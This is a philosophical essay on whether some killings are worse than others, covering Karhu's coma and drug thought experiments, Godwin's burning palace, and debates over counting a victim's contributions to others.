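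Perhaps ending a person's existence matters only when it also ends their conscious life. Karhu tests this with two victims who are conscious when attacked. One attacker causes a permanent vegetative state, and the other destroys the victim's reticular activating system. Neither victim will have another experience. If ending existence added to the wrong, the first attacker would do something worse merely because the attack damaged a different part of the brain. This comparison is more persuasive than the divided pedestrian because both injuries really happen and both victims lose everything they cared about.

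Hanser also uses the second definition to object that killing causes the "complete and permanent cessation" of the processes that keep the body alive, whereas a coma leaves them running. Karhu first considers permanence. Everyone dies eventually, so a killer only brings permanent death forward, and the question is whether it matters who causes that death.

Karhu imagines that Albert will catch an incurable, debilitating virus next week unless someone infects him with it today. Bernard will catch a different virus with the same symptoms next week whatever anyone does, and it will suppress the first virus if he already has it. Infecting Albert today would cause a lifelong illness, while infecting Bernard with the first virus today would cause only a week of illness. But either infection would make its victim ill just a week earlier than otherwise, and infecting Albert seems no worse than infecting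 Bernard. Karhu concludes that the difference an act makes to the victim is what counts.

He treats irreversibility the same way. Imagine a drug could revive a murder victim, but the killer knows its only owner will never use it. The murder is no less wrong than if the drug did not exist. As for the body, suppose a patient in a temporary coma is about to go on life support. Destroying the patient's brain before the machine is running would also stop the heart and lungs, but an attacker who waited until afterwards would leave them working. If stopping the body's processes were wrong in itself, waiting would make the attack less wrong, which is hard to accept.

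### Does it matter which month someone loses?

Karhu defends the second premise by imagining two men, Calvin and Dylan, who will each live for exactly 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Calvin is 500 months old and Dylan is 999. The next month would be equally good for both, so farewells or an unfinished project don't make Dylan's last month special. The premise implies that knocking either man out for his next month would be equally wrong.

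Karhu supports this with a thought experiment about two drugs. A fast drug makes people unconscious at once for a month. A delayed drug does nothing until the last month of life, and then makes them unconscious for all of it. Suppose someone secretly gives Dylan the fast drug and Calvin the delayed one. Both men lose their thousandth and last month, and only the delay differs, so the acts seem equally wrong. Now suppose Calvin gets the delayed drug and his identical twin Caleb gets the fast one. Each brother loses one of his 500 remaining months and is conscious for the rest, so these acts seem equally wrong as well. So drugging Dylan for his last month is as wrong as drugging Caleb for a month in middle age.

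Kamm's account of death suggests an objection. She thinks death is bad partly because it means "everything is all over for one", in addition to the goods the person misses. Dylan would suffer this extra badness if he lost his last conscious month, and Caleb would not. Karhu asks how large it could be. If it took three happy years to make up for it, a child who died after two happy years would have had a life that was bad overall, which he cannot believe. Even if it took only three months, discovering an alien species whose members live for one merry summer and die painlessly would mean that the universe contained less good than we thought. In any case, everyone suffers this badness once, so taking away someone's last month only makes it happen sooner.

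### Replies from defenders of equal wrongness

Daniel Cohen and Morgan Luck answered Lippert-Rasmussen in 2009 by giving up the claim that longer unconsciousness is always worse. They propose that the wrongness of making someone unconscious depends on the proportion of the victim's remaining conscious life that it takes. Killings and permanent comas take all of it, whether the victim had fifty years left or one, so they are all equally wrong and the contradiction disappears. The proposal also avoids the absurd result about a month's coma, which takes only one six-hundredth of the conscious life left to someone with fifty years ahead. Cohen and Luck would have to say that drugging Dylan with the fast drug is far worse than drugging Calvin with the delayed one, because Dylan loses all of his remaining conscious life and Calvin loses a five-hundredth of his.

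Cohen and Luck support their principle with two imaginary species, one living two years and the other 1,000. It seems worse to knock out a newborn of the short-lived species for a year than a newborn of the long-lived one. Karhu instead considers a one-year-old of the first species and a 999-year-old of the second. Each has one year left, so the principle implies that taking that year is equally wrong in both cases. He finds this hard to believe, since the first loses half of its conscious life and the second a thousandth. He suggests measuring the loss against the whole conscious life the victim would otherwise have had.

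This counterexample has the weakness he finds in Lippert-Rasmussen's argument. Both aliens lose consciousness permanently, so someone who thinks it equally wrong to kill either may think the same about putting either into a permanent coma. Temporary comas are a fairer test. On Cohen and Luck's principle, a month's coma for someone with two months to live is as wrong as a thirty-year coma for someone with sixty years to live, because each takes half of what remains. Hardly anyone would accept that, whatever they think about killing.

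Cohen and Luck also reject the view that Lippert-Rasmussen offers in place of equal wrongness, which he calls prioritarian. Prioritarians generally hold that a benefit or loss matters more the worse off the recipient is. Applied to killing, this would make it more wrong to take a given amount of good life from someone whose life has gone badly. Killing Poor could then be as wrong as killing Rich, because the extra weight would make up for Poor's smaller loss. But the gap in wrongness between killing Old and killing Young would grow, because Old has already had seventy more years than Young.

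Cohen and Luck argue that the prioritarian view conflicts with Lippert-Rasmussen's other two claims, just as equal wrongness does. It would conflict with them if it gave extra weight to losses from killing but not to losses from comas. A version that treated both alike seems consistent with those claims, provided that they cover only comparisons between people who are equally badly off.

Hanser's objections to the first premise fit the earlier account of the harm of death in *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (Hanser 2005), which compares dying with going blind. Losing one's sight is a harm because sight is an important human good, even if one's life goes better afterwards. Death takes away the vital powers on which all other human powers depend. How serious a harm is depends mainly on the kind of good lost, so nearly everyone suffers the same harm in dying. Someone with brighter prospects suffers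 a greater misfortune but not a greater harm. On this account, all murders could be roughly equally wrong even if their wrongness depends partly on harm.

In *On Harming and Killing*, McMahan (2005) answers Hanser with a dilemma about which powers count. If all of them do, killing a deaf and blind 20-year-old is less wrong than killing a healthy 90-year-old, because the 20-year-old has fewer powers to lose. If only a core shared by virtually all human beings counts, death probably harms the higher animals as much as it harms persons. Hanser could limit the core to higher psychological powers, but his account would then need a threshold much like McMahan's own. That change would also weaken his case against Karhu, since a permanent coma leaves people as unable to use their psychological powers as death does. (Karhu calls McMahan a prominent defender of equal wrongness, although McMahan wrote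 in 2008 that his book had "neither endorsed nor challenged" it.)

### Grading without proportion

The mixed view adds the victim's loss to a large fixed wrong, so the wrongness of a killing rises with the loss but not in proportion to it. If the fixed wrong is 100 and each lost year adds 1, killing someone with fifty years left scores 150, and killing someone with a month left scores about 100.1. On a strictly proportional scale, the first killing would be 600 times as wrong as the second, because fifty years is 600 months. Some people resist grading murders because they assume that the scale would have to be proportional.

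Many people would find that easier to accept, but Karhu's premises also count against the fixed part. They imply that killing someone who has a month to live is as wrong as putting someone into a month's coma in the middle of life, so the coma must also score about 100.1. Killing someone with fifty years left is then only one and a half times as wrong as putting someone into a coma for a month, which is almost as absurd as saying that the two are equally wrong. If the premises also hold for shorter periods, knocking someone out for an hour scores just over 100.

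Shrinking the fixed part solves this problem but gives up most of what made the view attractive. If murdering someone with fifty years left is at least 100 times as wrong as causing a month's coma, the fixed wrongness can be at most about 0.42, the amount the scale assigns to five months of lost life. Killing Young, who loses sixty years, is then about 100 times as wrong as killing Old, who loses two months. A scale with no fixed part could rise more gently. For instance, if wrongness were proportional to the square root of the months lost, killing Young would be about 19 times as wrong as killing Old. This scale fits both premises, but it still differs greatly from the common judgement about the village.

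Defenders of equal wrongness also have to accept something strange. If they reject the first premise, they must say that an attacker who permanently ends a person's conscious life does a lesser wrong if the body happens to keep working. If they accept it and reject the second, they have to explain where the argument from the drug cases fails. If they say that ending someone's conscious life early is always as wrong as murder, they must accept that giving Calvin the delayed drug is as wrong as shooting him, although he will be awake for another 41 years, while giving his twin the fast drug is a much lesser assault. Even without comas, the thesis seems to imply that giving a man a slow poison that will kill him in forty years, a month before he would have died anyway, is as wrong as shooting him today, because both are ways of killing him.

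People who accept both premises must say that murdering Old is no worse than putting Young into a two-month coma, other things being equal. The premises also make it easier to justify shooting down a hijacked airliner whose passengers are about to die anyway, which a German court refused to allow. Hanser's 2005 paper contains an even harder case for this view, in which one man murders another a few hours before hit men would have done it. If only the difference to the victim counts, the murder is as wrong as knocking him out for those few hours. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to doubt one of the premises, even if they can't say which one and don't believe that all murders are equally wrong.

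## Godwin's burning palace: saving the person who will do more for others

The researcher and the recluse lose the same 40 years, so only lost contributions could make one murder worse than the other. The classic argument for giving weight to a person's contributions comes from the English writer William Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, published in February 1793, and is about a rescue rather than a murder.

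Godwin imagines a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai and author of *Telemachus*, a novel full of moral and political lessons. A rescuer can save Fénelon or a servant, but not both. The servant is Fénelon's chambermaid in the 1793 edition and his valet in later ones. Godwin thinks few people would hesitate to save the archbishop.

### Why Fénelon comes first

Godwin gives two reasons for saving Fénelon, one of which is that he has higher faculties. Godwin thinks a man is worth more than a beast because he is capable of a more refined happiness, and that Fénelon is worth more than the servant for the same reason. This reason would apply even if Fénelon never helped anyone. It resembles the view that killing Bright is worse than killing Dull, which McMahan called shockingly elitist.

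Godwin's other reason is that everyone belongs to a society, and in some sense to the whole family of mankind, so we should save the life that will do most for the general good. Suppose the fire breaks out just as Fénelon has conceived the plan of *Telemachus*. Saving him will then help thousands of readers, because the book will cure them of "some error, vice and consequent unhappiness". Each of them will become a better member of society and help others in turn. But if Fénelon had already sent the book to the printer, his death would not deprive anyone of it. If someone else would have written an equally good book, readers would lose little by his death.

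Neither reason depends on who the rescuer is. Godwin concludes that the servant ought to choose to die rather than let Fénelon die, and that it makes no difference if the servant is the rescuer's mother (or, in later editions, father or brother). He asks what magic there is in the pronoun "my" that could overturn "the decisions of impartial truth". A relative may be foolish or dishonest, he argues, and their relation to the rescuer does not change that.

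One objection is that we owe our parents something for bringing us up. Godwin answers that a benefactor deserves esteem for meaning well, and deserves it equally whether the benefit went to me or to somebody else. He argues that two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the other. But this assumes that preferring someone means judging them to be better. Two mothers can each feed their own child first without disagreeing about which child is better, so they could both be right. Godwin does accept that, given how society currently works, people should ordinarily provide for their families before strangers, but he says that this argument has no force in more urgent cases, which presumably include a fire.

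### Samuel Parr's sermon and Godwin's reply

According to Godwin's *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), nobody tried to refute the book for more than four years. The attacks began in 1797. James Mackintosh, who had been friendly with Godwin, denounced the "New Philosophy" in a series of lectures, and Thomas Green wrote a pamphlet denying that usefulness is the test of virtue. On 15 April 1800 the clergyman Samuel Parr preached against universal philanthropy before the Lord Mayor of London. He warned of its "long and portentous train of evils" and suspected its champions of hypocrisy or delusion.

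In his reply, Godwin distinguishes the motive of an action from the criterion that makes it virtuous. He admits that his book was unfair to ordinary motives. He now thinks that people should usually look after their families first, because we have more opportunities to make the people around us happy, and that they should do so out of affection, which also makes us readier to help strangers. But he still holds that an action is virtuous only if it tends to increase pleasure overall, a criterion he says Parr shares, and that love for a parent must not "intrench upon an important and paramount public good".

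The reply explains why a good person would run to her mother and why we should be glad people have this impulse. But by Godwin's criterion, she would still be making a mistake if Fénelon's readers stood to gain enough. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks a daughter has a reason to save her mother simply because of their relationship. Green's more basic objection is that if usefulness isn't the only test, even an impartial rescuer might owe the servant something, such as a chance of rescue, despite the benefit to readers.

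### A surgeon instead of an archbishop

The philosopher Dan Brock, in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003), describes a choice between using a scarce medicine to save two patients or one surgeon, who will then save five others. Choosing the surgeon saves six lives instead of two. This is a cleaner test than Godwin's palace because the surgeon's contribution is saving lives rather than moral improvement, and we do not have to rank anyone's faculties.

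Brock starts by presuming that all benefits count, since the five lives are just as real if the surgeon saves them later. But he thinks it is unfair to favour the surgeon because of the lives she would save. He relies on John Broome's distinction between a person's claim to something, which is a duty owed to them, and other reasons for giving it to them. People with equal medical needs have equal claims to the medicine. The surgeon's usefulness is a reason to treat her, but it does not strengthen her claim. Brock accepts that the good she would do could be great enough to justify the unfairness.

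If we cannot save everyone, Brock thinks we should give each person a fair chance. In a simpler case, where we can save either an ordinary patient or a surgeon who would save one more person, he thinks the chances should be proportional to the number of people on each side. To apply this to a fire, suppose the researcher's 1,000 years would consist of 40 years for each of 25 patients. With 26 lives on the researcher's side and one on the recluse's, the recluse would get a 1 in 27 chance. Godwin would give the recluse no chance, but even Brock counts the 25 patients.

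The public seems less sympathetic. *Meaning, medicine and merit* (Mogensen 2019) cites an Australian survey in which 87 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with giving higher priority in public health services to people who contribute more to society. Only 39.2 percent strongly disagreed with giving priority to parents of young children, so people seem to object less to some ways of counting what a patient does for others.

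### Who needs the medicine and who needs the surgeon

Frances Kamm thinks it matters how the extra people would benefit. In a case of hers that Brock discusses, A, B and C will each die without a drug. We can give it to A, or to B, who runs fast enough to take a share of it to C. Kamm thinks it is fair to choose B because of his speed, since C needs the drug as directly as A does. Now suppose that B is instead a doctor, and that C needs an operation from him rather than the drug. Kamm thinks it would be unfair to A to choose B because he could save C in this way. In her view, we should aim for the best outcome of the kind that the drug is for, rather than the best outcome of any kind.

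James Griffin objected that the resource may be medical care as a whole, which includes doctors. On that view, saving lives by operating is what the resource is for. Brock doubts that this is the right way to look at the choice, and thinks preferring the doctor would be unfair to A in any case. In the burning palace, the researcher's patients need the researcher, not the rescuer's ladder, so on Kamm's view the rescuer should not count their 1,000 years.

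Kamm also thinks that some extra benefits are too small to count, even when people need the resource directly. *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution* (Cohen 2012) describes her example. A and B are dying and we have enough serum to save only one, but A needs slightly less, so saving A would leave enough to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks we should still hold a lottery between A and B. The sore throat is an "irrelevant utility", and would be even if we could cure a million of them, but saving C's leg would be relevant. In *Are there irrelevant utilities?*, Kamm (1998) argues that we should not always disregard the additional good we could do by helping one group over another. Her view makes sense if each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save somebody else's life.

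Broome objects, as Cohen also reports, that Britain's National Health Service gives out millions of painkillers for headaches. Because its budget is fixed, at some point someone's life goes unsaved as a result. A seminar handout, *Questions for Frances Kamm* (2006), similarly points out that one or two people might die while a cure for sore throats is being developed. If we accept these policies, we already weigh small benefits against lives. This problem doesn't arise for the researcher's patients, because each would gain decades. Most of Fénelon's readers would not, and whether many small benefits can add up to something as serious as a death is a separate question.

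### Does this treat the other patients as mere means?

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Kamm and Brock think that favouring people who are useful to others may break this rule. The patients we turn away can complain that we rejected them because they are not a means to anyone else's benefit. The surgeon has no complaint, since she gets the medicine she needs.

Mogensen thinks this objection is confused. Treating people as means is often harmless, as when he uses other philosophers to test his ideas. To treat someone as a *mere* means is to treat them almost like an object without sense or reason, and setting priorities by usefulness does not require that. A similar reply comes from du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* They imagine a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break solely because they will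 then make more clothes. He treats them as mere means even though the break is good for them, because their good does not matter to him. In the surgeon case, the two patients' lives do matter, but so do the lives of the surgeon's patients. This seems a sufficient answer to the Kantian objection. (Mogensen's own objection is to the message that such a policy would send in a public health service, which would have little force against a lone rescuer at a fire.)

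Du Toit and Millum go further and argue that direct and indirect benefits should count in the same way. In one case, C and D both need a life-saving treatment, and D has a sick child, E, who will die without D's care. In another, C needs a whole dose of a drug, while D and E need half a dose each. In both cases we can save either C alone or D and E together. If we save D and E, C seems to have the same complaint, if any, in each case, so it makes no difference that E benefits indirectly in the first.

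Du Toit and Millum use a similar comparison against the idea that benefits count only if they match the purpose of the treatment. If the drug treats cystic fibrosis, it seems no more acceptable to favour D when E has cystic fibrosis than when E has some other fatal disease. They suggest that people who object to counting indirect benefits are usually reacting to something else, such as the tiny size of the benefits or the unfairness of favouring people who are already better off. But favouring the better off can sometimes reduce inequality. In Mogensen's numerical example, treating a better-off man who will help two very badly off people leaves the four people involved with 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of well-being. Treating a worse-off man instead leaves them with 4, 4, 0 and 0. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0.4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

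The comparison between E's care and E's half-dose is a strong argument against ignoring indirect benefits on principle. It does not show that we must always save the greater number, a question du Toit and Millum leave open. A rescuer can therefore reasonably count the researcher's patients, whether doing so settles the choice or only improves the researcher's odds in a lottery.

### From saving to killing

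Even if a rescuer should save the researcher first, killing the researcher need not be the greater wrong, just as a reason to save Young before Old did not settle which murder was worse. If five doses of a medicine could save either the recluse, who needs all five, or five other people who need one each, we should presumably save the five. Yet murdering one of those five is no worse than murdering the recluse. Most people also think that you may save your own mother before a stranger, but they do not think that someone who murders her does a greater wrong than someone who murders the stranger. Godwin would reject the example of the mother because it depends on partiality, but the example of the doses does not.

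A rescuer who can save only one person has to choose between people who both need help. A murderer doesn't have to make that choice, because he could leave everyone alone. Godwin himself distinguishes our claims to other people's exertions from our claims to their forbearance, and thinks that forbearance is sometimes "a point of more pressing necessity". The researcher's usefulness affects whom a rescuer should save, but it's less clear why it should affect anyone's claim to forbearance.

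Moving from saving to killing requires the further premise that the patients' loss counts against the killer just as their gain counts in favour of the rescue. Cases in which killing may be permissible give this premise some support. Suppose a bystander can save three people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a side track. One person will die as a result if the recluse is on the side track, and 26 will die if the researcher is. Many people who would divert it towards the recluse would refuse to divert it towards the researcher. By Karhu's test, killing the researcher is then more wrong.

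Someone who believes in equal rights can accept that judgement, because the equal wrongness thesis does not cover effects on third parties. The 25 patients' loss makes the killing harder to justify without making it a greater wrong to the researcher. It is still an open question whether such a loss also makes an ordinary murder worse overall.

### The victim who costs more than he contributes

If lost contributions make a killing more wrong, then the losses that a death prevents for other people should make it less wrong. Imagine a third victim, the dependant, who is also innocent and has 40 good years ahead. His care will use up resources that would otherwise have given other people a total of 1,000 extra years of life.

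| Victim | Years the victim loses | Years other people lose | Total years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Recluse | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Dependant | 40 | −1,000 | −960 |

On a plain count of years, killing the dependant would produce a net gain of 960 years, so it would be right rather than merely less wrong. The problem also arises with a smaller burden. If his care took only 30 years from other people, killing him would result in a net loss of 10 years, a quarter of the loss from killing the recluse.

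Giving contributions less weight reduces the differences but does not change the ranking. Suppose that violating anyone's right not to be killed counts for 10,000, each year that other people lose adds one, and each year they gain subtracts one. Killing the researcher then scores 11,000, killing the recluse 10,000 and killing the dependant 9,000. Murdering a man who needs expensive care would still be the least of the three wrongs, because he is ill. Many people would see that as a good reason to leave contributions out altogether.

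Godwin comes close to accepting a similar conclusion about our own lives. He writes that if my death would promote the general good more than my life, "justice requires that I should be content to die", although he expects such cases to be extraordinary. But he treats it as obvious that society could never make it his duty to assassinate his neighbour. The seminar handout *Questions for Frances Kamm* asks whether cruelty, or a disorder that causes violent outbursts, should count against someone when we choose whom to save. Some people might say yes about violence because other people have a right not to be attacked, but the dependant doesn't threaten anyone's rights by needing care.

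One way to avoid the objection is to say that a victim's contributions can make killing him worse, but the burdens he places on others can never make it less bad. The dependant has a right not to be killed, and the people who would gain from his death have no right to that gain, so it cannot weaken his complaint. However, the researcher's patients may have no right to the research either. If gains don't count when people have no right to them, it seems that losses shouldn't count either.

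One possible answer is that taking help away from people is harder to justify than failing to provide it. Someone who burns down a warehouse of medicine wrongs the patients who were about to receive it, even if the medicine was a gift. But a man who murders a patient cannot excuse himself by saying that others will get the victim's medicine. So perhaps the patients' loss counts against the researcher's killer, while other people's gain does not count in favour of the dependant's killer. This asymmetry is plausible, but it treats the researcher's future work like medicine already in the warehouse. That comparison is doubtful because the researcher has not done the work yet and was free never to do it.

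### How far the consequentialist's replies go

Consequentialists can reply that the table leaves out side effects. Killing the dependant would cause grief, and other sick people who heard about it might fear for their lives and stop trusting their doctors. In real cases these harms could easily outweigh the savings. But much of the harm depends on people finding out, as in the case of a surgeon who secretly kills a patient for organs, and here the harm would have to outweigh 960 years of life. The reply also misses the main objection to killing the dependant, which is surely about what it does to him rather than how it frightens everyone else.

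A better reply treats rights as safeguards. People who tried to work out whose life left others worse off overall would make mistakes and favour their own interests, so it is safer to give everybody an equal right not to be killed. Brock's practical worries about indirect benefits support this. He notes that such benefits are hard to predict, there is no obvious point at which to stop counting them, and prejudice can distort the estimates, for example by undervaluing the work that women do at home. Du Toit and Millum reply that policy-makers could collect better data. That may be a sensible answer for health policy, but relying on it to decide whom to kill would be reckless. The safeguards explain why nobody should act on the table in practice, but not why killing the dependant would be wrong in the example, which stipulates that the numbers are certain.

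Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule against killing innocent people would probably work better without an exception for those who need expensive care, since anyone might become one of them. Killing the dependant is then wrong even if it would do more good than harm, and it breaks the same rule as killing the recluse. This is the most successful of the three replies, but it depends on what people fear and how well they can predict the future. If everyone could predict it accurately, a rule with a narrow exception might have better results.

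But this reply protects the dependant by excluding his effect on other people from the judgement of his murder, and the same reasoning excludes the researcher's contributions. If both murders break the same rule, it is hard to see why the researcher's should be worse. A rule could treat the murder of useful people as worse, but everyone else would then fear that their lives had less protection, and preventing that fear was the reason for an equal rule. A consequentialist could instead follow Godwin in separating motive from criterion, and say that people should treat the murders as equal even though they are not. The murder of the dependant would then still rank as the least bad.

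## The same contributions lost by murder, by retirement and by never being born

If we leave contributions out of the judgement, we avoid ranking the dependant's murder as the least bad, but we also ignore the deaths of 25 patients when we judge the researcher's killer. To find out how much those deaths should count, we can keep the patients' loss fixed at 1,000 years of life and change what causes it.

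Suppose the researcher is 40, would live to 80, and has not yet helped anyone. Someone might murder the researcher, or the researcher might die of an illness. A friend might talk the researcher into retiring early, using only honest arguments. A foundation might turn down the grant the project needs. Or the researcher's parents might have decided not to have a child. In every case nobody else does the work. Suppose also that the researcher would enjoy retirement or another job just as much as research, and that everyone making a decision knows the numbers.

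| How the work is lost | Who can complain of a wrong | What the researcher loses | What others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | The researcher, and perhaps the patients | 40 years | 1,000 years |
| Illness | Nobody | 40 years | 1,000 years |
| Honest persuasion to retire | Nobody | Nothing | 1,000 years |
| Refused grant | Nobody, if the decision was fair | Nothing | 1,000 years |
| Never being conceived | Nobody | Nothing, since there is no researcher | 1,000 years |

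The illness causes the same losses to the same people as the murder, so the losses alone can't make the murder wrong. But nobody is responsible for the illness, so this comparison doesn't show how much the losses matter when somebody is responsible for them. Retirement is a better test because the friend chooses to cause the loss.

### The equal-loss argument

1. If lost contributions made up much of the wrong of killing the researcher, then knowingly causing the same loss in another way would carry about that much wrong too.
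2. The friend who talks the researcher into retiring knowingly causes the same loss.
3. What the friend does is not nearly that wrong.
4. So lost contributions do not make up much of the wrong of killing the researcher, and most of it lies elsewhere.

If we simply count years, lost contributions make up 1,000 of the 1,040 years that the murder destroys. The friend would then do 96 percent as much wrong as the murderer, and 25 times as much as someone who murders the recluse, which hardly anyone could believe.

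David Hume used a similar comparison in *Of Suicide* to argue that suicide does not injure society. He writes that someone who dies by choice "only ceases to do good", and that if this is an injury at all, it is "of the lowest kind". An old man is entitled to resign his office to ease his last years, and Hume thinks the public would lose no more by his death than by his resignation. Hume considers only the public's loss here, not the loss to family and friends. He also thinks that nobody has to do society a small good if it means great harm to himself. That principle does not settle the researcher's case, because 1,000 years of life is not a small good.

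A critic of the third premise could say that the friend behaves terribly, since 25 people will die. The strength of this objection depends on how much work it takes to save them. Spread over 40 years, saving each patient takes the researcher about 19 months of work. Many people admire those who devote a career to others without thinking that everyone must do so. But if the researcher had already found the cure and only had to publish it, persuading them to delete the file would be dreadful, because they could save 25 people with almost no effort and surely ought to. The third premise is therefore plausible only while the researcher is morally free to stop. While that is so, exhaustion would be reason enough for the friend's advice, whereas nobody's exhaustion could justify murdering the recluse. By Karhu's test, the objection to the advice is much weaker than the objection to the murder.

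The first premise assumes that a loss has the same weight wherever it occurs. Shelly Kagan criticised this kind of assumption in what he called contrast arguments. The best known, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is by James Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought the two men behave equally badly, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan replied that this follows only if moral factors add up, and asked why they should not multiply instead.

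If the loss and the rights violation multiply, the equal-loss argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the total number of years it destroys, multiplied by one if the act violates someone's rights and by zero if it doesn't. The friend's advice then scores 0, killing the recluse 40 and killing the researcher 1,040. On this formula, lost contributions make a murder much worse even though they add nothing to the wrongness of honest advice. The formula is not believable, since it makes one murder 26 times as wrong as the other, but a milder version might be.

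Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that whether values add up matters only when the parts can exist independently. Nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. Similarly, 1,000 years of contributions can be lost only in some particular way, such as through a murder, an illness or a free decision. If so, the retirement case shows how much the loss counts against the person who caused it when the researcher freely agreed to stop, but not how much the loss counts on its own. The case still shows that causing the loss is not a grave wrong in itself, but it leaves open whether the loss makes a murder worse.

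### Do the patients have a right to the work?

Warren Quinn's argument about killing also helps to explain why the researcher is free to stop. In his view, a person's body is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. If other people could injure or kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Similarly, if the patients' need gave them a right to the next 40 years of research, talented people would owe their careers to whoever could benefit most.

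Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn's argument would support almost any ranking of rights. For example, ranking rights concerning the upper half of the body above rights concerning the lower half would also give people a say over their bodies. Fiona Woollard tries to repair the argument with the idea of imposition, which happens when one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what belongs to another. She argues that we need protection against being harmed by others and also permission not to help them, because a duty to help puts our bodies and belongings at their service. On this view, nobody may murder the researcher, but the researcher may retire.

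The permission has limits, as the case of the finished cure suggests, and people can give it up by making promises. Researchers who have enrolled patients in a trial owe them something they don't owe strangers with the same disease. Public money can create duties too. If a committee knowingly refuses the grant and funds a worse project, taxpayers can complain that it has failed at its job, even though no applicant has a right to the money. A private donor has more freedom, but neither the donor nor the committee murders the patients by refusing to fund the research.

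### The thief's excuse

The strongest reply to the equal-loss argument is that a wrongdoer may have to answer for losses that someone else could cause without doing wrong. Suppose a collector owns the last doses of a rare drug and is about to sell them to some patients, though he has no duty to do so. If he changes his mind, the patients may have no complaint. But if a thief takes the drug and they die, the thief can hardly excuse himself by saying that the collector might have kept it.

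American courts recognise a similar principle. In *Riggs v. Colis* (Idaho Court of Appeals, 1985), Wayne Martinelli had attacked David Riggs with a knife in a tavern. Riggs's friend Danny Knapp started towards them, but John Colis pointed a second knife at Knapp and said, "Don't move." Riggs sued Colis, who had never touched him. The court relied on a rule that anyone who intentionally prevents necessary aid is liable for the physical harm that results. It sent the case back because a jury might find that Colis meant to stop the rescue.

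Under the rule, a stranger who stops a bystander from helping has to pay for the harm even if the bystander had no duty to help. Someone who did not create a danger ordinarily has no such duty, an established principle that the defendant relied on in the Californian case *Soldano v. O'Daniels*.

This partly answers the doubt about treating future research like medicine in a warehouse. Knapp had not yet helped Riggs either, but he had decided to and was on his way. Killing a researcher in the middle of a project likewise overrides a decision to help. Killing a five-year-old who would have become a researcher does not, because the child has not yet made such a decision. The comparison with the thief therefore gives more support to counting work the victim has begun or firmly intends than to counting mere potential.

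Philosophers discuss the same issue through cases in which someone removes something that would have saved lives. In one of McMahan's, a man leaps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net below him, and the man's enemy pulls it away. McMahan counts this as killing. In another, a woman learns that her accountant has misunderstood her and is about to give away a tenth of her income, which would save people in a remote village. She phones to stop him, and McMahan counts this as letting the villagers die. Unlike the enemy, the woman is taking back something of her own.

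*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that this classification is circular. People may permissibly use resources that properly belong to them, so McMahan seems to classify withdrawing one's own aid as letting die because he already thinks it is permissible. The objection matters if we want the difference between killing and letting die to explain which acts are permissible. It doesn't affect the thief argument, which openly depends on who had the right to decide. The murderer is responsible for the patients' loss because the researcher, not the murderer, had the right to give or withhold the work.

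Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, puts such acts in a separate category. He thinks preventing a rescue infringes a right against interference, as killing does, but is otherwise morally on a par with letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that it is worse than letting die if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the person who interferes. The researcher's work does not belong to the murderer, so the patients could have a right that other people not forcibly cut off the researcher's help, even though they have no right against the researcher to receive it.

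That distinction also gives a better reason for treating the dependant's burdens differently. The researcher's patients can complain that the killer forcibly cut off help they were going to receive, but nobody can complain of such interference if the dependant is left alone.

### An aggravation rather than a separate wrong

The comparison with the thief supports counting lost contributions as an aggravation, which makes an already wrong act worse. To test this with self-defence, suppose the researcher attacks a jogger with a knife, and she can survive only by killing the researcher. She knows about the 25 patients. Few people would say that she must let herself die for their sake, or that she does them a grave wrong by surviving. The patients lose as much as they would if the researcher were murdered, but their loss doesn't aggravate her act because it wasn't already wrong.

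The bystander with the runaway trolley justifies killing the person on the side track on the grounds that more people will live, so deaths among the researcher's patients count directly against his justification. The jogger's justification is that somebody is trying to kill her, which does not depend in the same way on how many people live.

It is harder to say how much worse the loss makes a wrong. Suppose a jealous colleague forges a letter that convinces the researcher that the project is hopeless, and the researcher retires. On the earlier illustrative scale, violating someone's right not to be killed counts for 10,000 and each year that others lose adds 1. If the forgery by itself counts for 10 and the patients' loss adds its full weight of 1,000, the forgery scores 1,010. If the loss instead increases any wrong by the same percentage, it raises murder from 10,000 to 11,000 but the forgery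 only from 10 to 11.

The second method gives absurd results in emergencies. Imagine that 25 people are drowning, and a man falsely tells a woman who is about to row out to them that the coastguard has already rescued them. His lie might be as bad as murder, but the second method makes it only a tenth worse than an ordinary lie. Even the first method seems to give each lost year too little weight here. The lie may be so bad because the woman ought to row out, which gives the drowning people a claim to help that the researcher's patients lack. It may also matter that their deaths are minutes away, although it isn't obvious why it should if the patients' deaths are just as certain. Lost contributions could therefore make a murder much worse, and people who dislike ranking murders by the victim's usefulness can't assume that the difference is always trivial.

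### Killing in order to stop the work

Most murderers do not care about their victims' work, but some kill because of it. A soldier might shoot the only doctor in a besieged town so that the wounded will die. The doctor has the same complaint the recluse would have. The wounded have a further complaint, because the soldier is attacking them too, as the enemy attacks the falling man by taking away his net. So we can explain why this murder is especially terrible without saying that the doctor is wronged more because he is useful.

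Unlike the aggravation from lost contributions, this further wrong does not depend on what the wounded actually lose. If another doctor gets into the town the next morning and treats everyone, the soldier has still tried to kill the wounded. A robber who shoots the same doctor for his watch does not try to kill the patients, even if they all die as a result.

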